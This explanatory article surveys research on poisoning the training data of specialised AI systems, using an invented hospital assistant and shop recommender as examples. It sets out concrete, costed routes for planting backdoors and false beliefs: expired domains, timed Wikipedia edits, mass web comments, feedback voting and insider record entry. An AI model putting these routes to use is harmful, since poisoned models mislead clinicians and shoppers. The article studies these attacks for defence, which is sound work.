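# Poisoned training data in specialised AI systems: wrong medical advice and hidden brand promotion

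## What does it mean to poison a specialised AI system?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples, so anyone who supplies some of those examples can influence the system without breaking into it after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, and then language models.

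Many of the systems now at risk are domain models, which are AI systems trained or adapted for one field, such as medicine or shopping. Two invented cases will serve as running examples.

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers clinicians' questions about treatment. Someone has added documents to its training data that recommend the wrong drug for one condition. The assistant recommends that drug when asked about the condition, but answers well on everything else.

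An online shop runs a recommender system, software that ranks items for each user based on records of what users rated, viewed or bought. A seller wants as many shoppers as possible to see one product, the target item, and creates records that make the product look like a natural choice for those shoppers.

### Where the data enters

A language model like the hospital's goes through several rounds of training, and each draws on different data from different people.

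Pretraining is the first and largest round. The model learns to predict the next token (the unit of text it reads, roughly a short word or part of one) across huge amounts of general text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape this text from a wide range of public sources, and nobody can read it all. An attacker at this stage needs only a page that the scraper collects, not a connection to the hospital. A New York University team tested false medical text at this stage.

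In continued pretraining, a developer takes a finished base model and trains it further on text from one field. For the hospital, that might mean journal articles, treatment guidelines and clinical notes. There is far less of this specialised text than general web text, so a single false document makes up a larger share of it. People also tend to trust specialised text more. A developer who starts from someone else's base model inherits whatever that model has already learned.

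Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage of training that uses example questions and answers. It often includes training on people's ratings of the model's answers, and developers may deliberately collect such data from many people. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case, close to the hospital example, in which an insider who can submit feedback on a clinical model's answers slowly biases its medication recommendations. They estimate that the hospital would need 6 to 12 months to notice, because the bias would look like ordinary variation between clinicians. The case illustrates how such an attack could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

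The shop recommender learns from a log of user actions rather than from documents, and anyone with an account can add to that log by clicking, rating or buying. It also retrains on new records as they come in, so an attacker has new chances to poison it after launch.

### One false record, and when dilution fails

The simplest possible dose model predicts the average of the doses on record. Give it nine true records of 5 mg and one false record of 50 mg, and it predicts

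(9 × 5 + 50) / 10 = 9.5 mg,

nearly double the right dose. With 999 true records and the same false one, it predicts

(999 × 5 + 50) / 1,000 = 5.045 mg,

which is off by less than 1%. More generally, if a share *r* of the records carries a false value *F* and the rest carry the true value *T*, the average is *T* + *r*(*F* − *T*). The share *r* is the poisoning rate. Researchers count it in tokens, documents or user profiles depending on the system, so rates from different studies don't always compare.

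In the formula, *r* is the poisoned share of the records that bear on the question, so adding honest data dilutes a fixed amount of poison only if that data is about the same question. Suppose the hospital's archive holds a million records, and only ten of them concern a certain rare drug, nine true and one false. The poisoning rate of the whole archive is one in a million, but the predicted dose for that drug is still 9.5 mg, because the other 999,990 records are about something else.

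A language model generalizes between related drugs, so clean text on neighboring topics may offer some resistance to poisoning. But it can learn the facts peculiar to one drug only from text about that drug. Vassilev and colleagues note a similar pattern in simpler models, where an attack on one subgroup of the data needs a number of poisoned samples proportional to the subgroup's size.

The shop has the same weakness. Suppose it shows, beside a coffee grinder, the cleaning brush that customers most often bought with it. Twelve customers bought brush A and nine bought brush B. Then four fake profiles, which are invented accounts whose purchases are meant to mislead the recommender, buy the grinder with brush B. Brush B now leads by 13 to 12, so every later visitor to the grinder's page sees it. A small change that would only shift an average slightly can reverse a ranking. On a grinder with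 thousands of sales, four accounts would usually change nothing.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) present evidence against the idea that clean data dilutes poison. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, a word or phrase that activates the planted behavior. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, that model should have been much harder to poison than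 the small ones.

The dose example suggests that this result may depend on how rare the trigger is. An odd trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so there are almost no true records to dilute the false ones. If that is right, the result doesn't carry over directly to the hospital, where real documents about a real disease compete with the forged ones. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests, but not false beliefs. Abtahi and colleagues claim more broadly that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI however large the dataset. That claim has decent support for behavior behind a trigger, but it goes beyond anything Souly and colleagues measured when applied to a wrong belief about a common drug.

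### Warfarin doses: the early experiments

Researchers had poisoned a medical dose model years before anyone worried about medical chatbots. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize the mean squared error,

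(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *y*ᵢ is the true value for record *i*. Some variants add a penalty on large weights. With no inputs at all, the best constant is the plain average, so the dose example above is the smallest case of the same thing. Squaring is what gives a false record its leverage, since an error twice as large counts four times as much.

One of their three datasets covered 5,700 patients on warfarin, an anticoagulant. The model predicted each patient's dose from demographic details, variants of two genes and other medication. The attack involved two nested problems. Training finds the best weights for the poisoned data, and the attacker searches for the false records that make those weights perform worst.

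Before poisoning, the median predicted dose was 30 mg a week. Poisoning 20% of the training data changed the dose predicted by LASSO, a common variant of the model, by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. The paper's text calls these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so "at least" is the safer reading. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

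A follow-up, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), tested an amount that an attacker could more plausibly control than one record in five. Adding 2% of poisoned data to the warfarin dataset raised the typical error of the dose models by roughly 30%, from about 8.50 to 11.07. Fifty-nine contributors had supplied the dataset's records, each providing 1.7% on average, so a single dishonest contributor of ordinary size could do damage on that scale.

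Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defense, TRIM, which fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats until the result settles. In most of their experiments, the error was within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. That is impressive, but the algorithm takes the number of poisoned records as an input, which a real defender would have to guess. Its mathematical guarantee also may not cover rare topics. Let α be the ratio of false records to genuine ones. For ordinary regression, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an error at most 1 + α/(1 − α) times that of the clean model, but only on some share 1 − α of the genuine records. At α = 0.2, the factor is 1.25 and the guarantee leaves out a fifth of the genuine patients, which could include everyone in a small group with unusual doses.

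### Broken everywhere, or wrong in one place

The warfarin attack degraded the whole model. Researchers call this an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers can usually detect such attacks by watching standard performance measures, because the damage is large and general. A targeted attack changes the output for a small number of chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places attacks on a subpopulation between the two. In these, the attacker picks a kind of case, such as patients with one condition, without knowing the individual patients in advance.

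Both running examples belong at the narrow end, which helps the attacker because the damage barely affects overall test scores. If 3 questions in a 1,000-question medical exam concern the poisoned condition, getting all three wrong lowers the score by 0.3 percentage points, too little to prompt an investigation. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves that under some assumptions no defense against such subgroup attacks is possible.

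Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. Researchers usually report a backdoor's attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted, but they define success separately for each study. Souly and colleagues also checked that their model, which was trained to switch to German when given the trigger, stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

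If the hospital assistant had a backdoor, it would recommend the wrong drug only when a question contained a particular odd phrase, which someone would have to put there. An assistant poisoned without a backdoor would give the wrong answer to every clinician who asked about the condition, and the attacker would not need to do anything after training. The second design is more worrying as a way to harm patients at large.

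The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, describe attacks in which the trigger is a whole topic, such as a particular politician, and ordinary users set it off without knowing. They also assume that data poisoning involves a trigger. The definition in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy requires only that the attacker control part of the training data, so it covers both kinds.

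### What poisoning is not

A clerk who mistypes 5 mg as 50 mg shifts the average as far as a forger who makes the same change deliberately. Poisoning differs from honest error in intent, which the record doesn't show. Intent still matters in practice because honest errors tend to scatter and partly cancel, while an attacker can make false entries that all shift the result in the same direction and resemble genuine data. In the 2018 regression study, Jagielski and colleagues tested standard statistical methods for handling noisy data against their attacks. None worked consistently, and in some cases they made the error larger than using no defense.

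Language models also generate false answers, a failure known as hallucination. A model may fluently state a false dose that appears nowhere in its training data. Chen and colleagues trace many such answers to incomplete, outdated or conflicting sources, with no attacker involved. One wrong answer from the hospital assistant is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tampered with it.

False documents can also reach a model through retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model without retraining it. An assistant that retrieves a forged guideline may repeat it even if its training data was clean. Once the forgery is deleted, the next answer can be right, whereas deleting a document that the model has already trained on doesn't change the model. Usage varies, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*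 (2025) lists retrieval alongside pretraining and fine-tuning as a place where poisoning happens. It is more useful to reserve "data poisoning" for training data, because the two problems need different repairs.

Finally, someone with access to the model can change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, without touching the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. A hospital that downloads such a model could audit every document it later adds and find nothing wrong, and a backdoor in the download can survive the hospital's own fine-tuning. Data poisoning and model poisoning overlap, since an attacker can train a model on poisoned data and then upload it. The 2025 review therefore records, for each attack, whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data to someone else who did.

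## How does tainted material get into the training data?

Most poisoning experiments start with the attacker's material already in the dataset and measure its effect, leaving aside how it would get there. To get material into the hospital assistant's training data, an attacker might buy a web domain, edit an encyclopedia, comment under someone else's article, upload a dataset, vote on a chatbot's answers or type entries into patient records. These routes require anything from no special access to a hospital job, and the evidence for them ranges from careful measurement to guesswork.

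### Expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could be sure of getting material into a well-known dataset, rather than publishing it and hoping a crawler would find it.

One inexpensive way to poison large image datasets is to exploit how publishers distribute them. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, a publisher usually releases a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some site owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys one can put anything at the old address.

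The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for US$60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. The researchers bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and served only error messages from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

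The researchers looked for anyone who had already carried out such an attack and found no one. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small, careful attack.

A simple fix is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But this check also discards many harmless images, because sites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only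 where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

The hospital's language model is less exposed to this trick because its web text mostly comes from archives that store the page itself. Someone who buys a domain after the crawl can't change the stored copy and has to wait for the next crawl.

### A well-timed edit to Wikipedia

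Anyone can edit Wikipedia, though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a false edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot even if volunteers later undo it. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given page.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They based this on 18 months of editing history because they considered it unethical to make the edits themselves. The estimate doesn't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower it, and it assumes the attacker gets only one try per article. Most of the other languages they studied were easier targets than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

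The average matters less to the hospital than what happens to a single page. The researchers point out that an attacker could choose articles that few editors watch. An article on a rare drug is likely to be one of them, and there is also little accurate text about such a drug to dilute a false statement.

If Wikipedia held each copied article for a day before finalizing it, instead of five minutes, editors would catch about 90% of the bad edits instead of 50%. The team reported the weakness to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged it.

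### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern training corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus, while 97% of the documents available there come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could get material into the Common Crawl data by posting comments on ordinary websites, without owning any of the sites or knowing which pages a developer will use.

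They split the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data into three factors, each conditional on the one before:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text. To measure it, the researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of real pages with short texts of their own, then ran a standard extraction program. The planted text remained in 71.9% of cases.

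P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters developers use to discard junk. Rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and an automatic quality score passed 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134,

or about 0.13%, one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%.)

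Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of documents in the corpus. It also compares an attacker who comments everywhere with the whole of Wikipedia, which nobody could rewrite. If an attacker can alter only 6.5% of Wikipedia, that portion is about 0.004% of the corpus. Comments still give attackers a much larger opening than Wikipedia does.

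An attacker who wants *n* documents in the training data has to try about *n*/P(include) pages. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, that means

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages.

Only 3.4% of those pages have a comment section, so the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments. Commenting may also require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 accepted posts without one. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they survived the later stages as often as the rest, the chance of inclusion would drop to about 0.03% and the attacker would have to try roughly 820,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

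The team simulated all of this, posting comments only on its own private test sites because tests on live sites could have harmed them. A comment system in a page's code doesn't prove that a stranger's comment would appear there, or that it would stay up until a crawler visited. Spam filters and moderators would both push the true figure below 0.13%. The team took its training-data filters from a single open pipeline, the one behind Dolma 3, and used Common Crawl in place of commercial developers' private crawlers, which may behave differently.

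### Advertisements fail, and false claims survive rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that a seller can't get promotional text into the training data by buying advertisements and letting crawlers collect them. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. When the team reloaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents never reach the page's own text. About 6% of the slots did contain readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

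Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues put several kinds of poisoned text through this step. Gibberish of the kind used in backdoor experiments survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger from another attack survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company or its product was better than a rival survived in 65.3%.

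The difference makes sense because a good paraphrase drops a text's oddities but keeps its meaning, including any false claims made in fluent prose. Rewriting therefore looks like a decent defense against backdoors that depend on a strange phrase, but a poor one against wrong treatment advice or praise for a product. Graf and colleagues used claims of the second kind when they later trained small models on planted brand preferences.

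### Do commercial filters make this hard?

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argued that the large AI companies filter their data heavily enough to make poisoning difficult. Graf and colleagues' test gives this view some support, as the filters discarded more than 94% of the pages with planted comments.

The filters would have discarded nearly all of those pages anyway. Only 7.2% passed with their original comments, compared with 5.5% after the swap. The filters score a page as a whole, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. That may also be why survival did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds. A filter like this removes poisoned and clean pages at similar rates, and an attacker can make up for the loss by posting more.

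In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, which offers website owners a stream of faulty material to hide in their pages for crawlers to collect (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Anyone with a website can use it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked code from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. They then ran the code through a public filtering pipeline for programming data, which let through 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from real projects.

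Zhang and colleagues also traced the output of Poison Fountain and two tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Common Crawl held 564 documents from three known sources. That is more than the 250 in the backdoor result, but that result doesn't carry over, because the tools produce assorted nonsense and errors rather than hundreds of documents teaching the same thing. In FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers train on, the team confirmed only one page, which supports the view that filtering works.

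Commercial developers keep their filters secret, and these may well be better than the open filters measured so far. Developers could, for example, pay for a strong model to check medical claims against trusted references. The open filters judge only whether a page looks like good text, but to stop wrong treatment advice, a filter has to recognize that it is wrong. The reassuring view is therefore plausible for gibberish but unproven for fluent falsehoods. It also covers only the largest companies, and TechRadar itself notes that narrower systems, such as those in hospitals, have fewer checks.

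### Shared datasets for fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model often start from example questions and answers that someone else has published. An attacker can poison this material by opening an account on a site that hosts datasets and uploading a collection, or by getting a contribution accepted into a collection that other people maintain.

A hash confirms only that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released, so it can't detect poisoning by the publisher. Carlini and colleagues assume throughout that the publisher is honest. They also found that people seldom download the billion-image datasets whole and instead take smaller collections drawn from them, so a bad entry in the original can reappear in a dataset with a different name.

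Spot checks can easily miss tainted material. Suppose a hospital downloads 10,000 medical questions and answers, and 50 of them give the wrong drug for one condition. A pharmacist who reads 100 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the bad entries, and would still have to notice that it is wrong.

Researchers mostly have to infer how often anyone plants such a dataset. The nearest analysis for health care is a scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, in which a poisoned medical model from a single vendor reaches 50 to 200 institutions at once. They assign medium confidence to the scenario, which concerns a finished model rather than a dataset.

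### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Some developers train on users' reactions to a chatbot's answers. The attacker then needs only an ordinary account, but can't write the training text directly, since the model composes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can get around this by getting the model to sometimes produce a false statement and voting for it whenever it appears.

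Hillel and colleagues first measured the most that poisoned feedback could do, using direct access to the training data to make 200 of 2,000 feedback examples favor invented facts. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93% of open questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ordinary users can only write prompts and vote on answers, but the researchers report that hundreds of such interactions were enough to implant false claims, fake financial news and insecure programming habits. They tested open models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and a single user of a popular service would supply far less than a tenth of the feedback.

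Companies train models on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how developers used "love" reactions from the live Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received that reaction. Because the reactions are so rare, one persistent user can have a disproportionate influence unless the company limits how much each account counts. Someone who reacts to 1,000 messages supplies as many reactions as ordinary users do across a million messages.

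Other developers have become wary of user votes for reasons unrelated to attackers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in production, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and that models trained to predict those votes came to score long-winded answers higher. The developers stopped optimizing for the votes directly and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. A malicious voter would still have some influence, though probably much less than in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

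### People who enter clinical records

When a hospital trains an AI system on its own records, the training data includes whatever its staff typed into them. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation clerks, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who routinely enter data into these systems. Any of them could add false data without access to the model's code or the computers that train it. A false entry by an authorized employee also looks like any other entry in the access log.

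Privacy law makes such entries harder to find. A forger who spreads false notes across many patients' records leaves a pattern that appears only when someone compares them. Abtahi and colleagues argue that American and European privacy rules can restrict those comparisons, particularly between institutions.

Abtahi and colleagues also describe a scenario that needs no insider. A coordinated group books real appointments and recites scripted medical histories. Software that writes up consultations enters these false histories into the patients' records, and other AI systems later learn from them. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. They describe all eight of their scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents, so the insider route is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The closest thing to a measurement is the warfarin experiment,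 in which roughly one contributor's share of false records made the dose predictions clearly worse.

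## How much false medical text changes a model?

In January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues at New York University published the best-known test of this question in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced a small part of a large training collection with false medical articles, trained language models on the result, and compared them with models trained on clean text.

The collection was The Pile, a public body of text that developers often use to train language models. TechSpot reports that the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentioned those topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write the false articles. One example, according to NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

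NYU Langone also says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which is probably a mistake. Outsiders can't alter the data OpenAI uses to pretrain GPT-4, and TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only in an estimate of what a larger attack would cost.

In the first runs, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The models then gave more false answers on the attacked topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the team had not targeted. TechSpot does not report the size or cause of this spillover. The models may have learned a general pattern of unsafe medical writing as well as the specific false claims. For the hospital, this means an attack on one drug could also affect advice about others.

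### Two thousand articles about vaccines

The team then tested a smaller amount of false text. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false text about vaccines raised harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The false text consisted of 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost US$5 to generate.

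TechSpot gives another figure for the same rate, reporting that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. The two numbers may come from different runs. Neither account gives the error rate of the clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 7% the poison caused. The 4.8% rise could also be either relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would make that 14.8%, while a relative rise of 4.8% would make it about 10.5%. On either reading, Tangermann's claim that the model "falls apart" is too strong.

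The finding has decent support because the team compared its poisoned models with matched clean ones, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a later study of false text from Facebook, points out. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary for people who work on patient safety, warns that poisoned models could compromise patients' safety. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers.

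The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Exams can easily miss harm confined to one rare condition, but this harm also spread to other medical subjects. One possible explanation is that a model can still pick the right option in an exam question while writing something harmful when it answers freely. Careful prompting and instruction tuning (further training on example instructions and answers) didn't repair the models. However, NYU Langone reports that a screen based on a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

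The false share of the text on vaccines was much higher than 0.001%. If one document in 1,000 was about vaccines, for example, the false share was about 1%. For a drug that few people write about, 2,000 false articles could easily outnumber the accurate ones.

### Share or number?

The New York team also estimated what a similar attack would take against the largest LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters. TechSpot quotes their estimate as 40,000 articles for under US$100. That is 20 times the vaccine experiment's 2,000 articles and $5, because Meta trained LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the experiment used 100 billion.

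The estimate therefore assumes that the attacker has to keep the poisoned share at 0.001%. If the number of false articles matters rather than their share, the original 2,000 would be enough for the larger model too. In either case, the cost of writing the articles hardly matters, but placing them is difficult. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to try posting on about 1.5 million pages to get 2,000 documents into the training data, and on about 30 million to get 40,000 in.

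Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. In their experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models also received more clean data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's.

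Larger models might be easier to poison, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. To check, the researchers held model size fixed and varied the amount of clean data, training their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, published charts of these runs. In the smallest model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean data.

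The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises when text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the poisoned models ended training with increases above 200. In a separate test, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

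### Why 250 documents may not change a medical belief

Those 250 documents taught gibberish after a trigger, with no honest text to compete against. A rough model shows how much such competition could matter for a belief. Let *n* be the number of false documents on a topic, *N* the number of clean documents in the whole collection, and *q* the share of those clean documents that state the truth about the topic. The false share of what the model reads on that topic is then

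*s* = *n* / (*n* + *qN*).

For an invented trigger, *q* is zero, so *s* is 100% however large the collection grows. The attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern. For vaccines, *q* is well above zero. If a collection has 100,000 honest documents on vaccines and 2,000 false ones, *s* is about 2%. A collection 20 times larger with the same mix of subjects has 2 million honest documents on vaccines, so the same 2,000 false ones make up only 0.1%. Bringing *s* back to 2% would take 40,000 false documents, which matches the New York team's estimate.

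So both results could be right, with triggers needing a constant number of poisoned documents and contested facts needing a constant share. But the formula is only a sketch. It treats every document as equally persuasive and ignores Souly and colleagues' point that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

It is also hard to decide which documents to count as accurate. *Believe It or Not (2025)*, a study of implanted false facts, found that fine-tuning on documents clearly marked as false could still shift a model's answers toward the false claims, even though the models easily identified the documents as false when asked directly. An article that repeats a vaccine myth to refute it may therefore do less good than intended, although the study tested labeled falsehoods and not real refutations.

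Gibberish is also easy to teach because any string of nonsense counts as a success, whereas to express a false belief a model has to state one particular claim in fluent prose, however the clinician words the question. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure programming habits or to get around safety training, and that nobody yet knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for more harmful behavior or for models above 13 billion parameters. A false medical belief could take far more than 250 documents, and one about a common treatment probably does.

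### Which effects survive later training

Before releasing a chatbot, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this training, but they found that the German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied Poison Fountain.) They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

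They planted four kinds of behavior, three of them behind a trigger:

- Gibberish survived almost perfectly. After both steps, some models still produced it for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger, and behaved normally without it.
- Repeating the private text that came before the trigger also survived. In models above 1 billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more of that text than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
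- Compliance with harmful requests did not appear. Safety training gets no credit for this, because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers in the first place.
- False or biased comparisons survived without any trigger.

The comparisons are the closest match to the two running examples. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. They planted a randomly chosen favorite for each pair of products and the wrong answer for each pair of facts, for example that California is larger than Texas. They then tested each model with new questions, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite. This happened more often in the poisoned models than in the clean ones, by at most about 25 percentage points.

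This is a looser measure than the one in the vaccine experiment. The poisoning counts as successful if the model rates the false sentence as slightly more likely than the true one, even if it would rarely write the false sentence unprompted. Still, the largest model did answer a question by saying that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The models were also undertrained, and facts they had only half learned may be easier to overturn. They had completed 5% of the full training run for this model family, and the largest averaged 51% on a set of general tests where the fully trained version scored 63%.

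Zhang and colleagues tested false beliefs only with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Because training many models is expensive, they tried lower doses for just one behavior, producing gibberish. Their often-quoted finding that 0.001% is enough applies only to that behavior, and the dose they used for false beliefs was 100 times larger. Their results also can't show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens.

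### Overwriting facts in a finished model

In continued pretraining, the attacker has to overturn answers that the base model already gets right. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tests this attack on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, an open model family.

They paired simple questions with a true and a false answer, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. Most of the questions came from general knowledge, mathematics and chemistry. To see which answer a model preferred, they computed

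Δ = log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(false answer | question),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each answer. If it gives cheetah 0.6 and tiger 0.1, Δ is log 6, or about 1.8 with natural logarithms. If poisoning swaps the two probabilities, Δ becomes −1.8. The team also had the models write answers and sorted these into correct, poisoned and ambiguous.

When 10% of the training passages carried the false answer, the models gave it 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its results support that only for the top of the range. The share of ambiguous answers changed little, so the false answer mostly replaced correct ones.

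These percentages and the 0.001% figure measure different things. The training text in this experiment consisted only of passages about the tested facts, so the poisoning rate is the false share of the text on the topic, *s* in the formula above. The team wrote about 700 passages per fact on average, so a rate of 50% means roughly 350 false passages and 350 true ones. To reach that rate, an attacker would need thousands of false articles for a common drug with thousands of honest ones, but only nine for a drug with nine honest articles.

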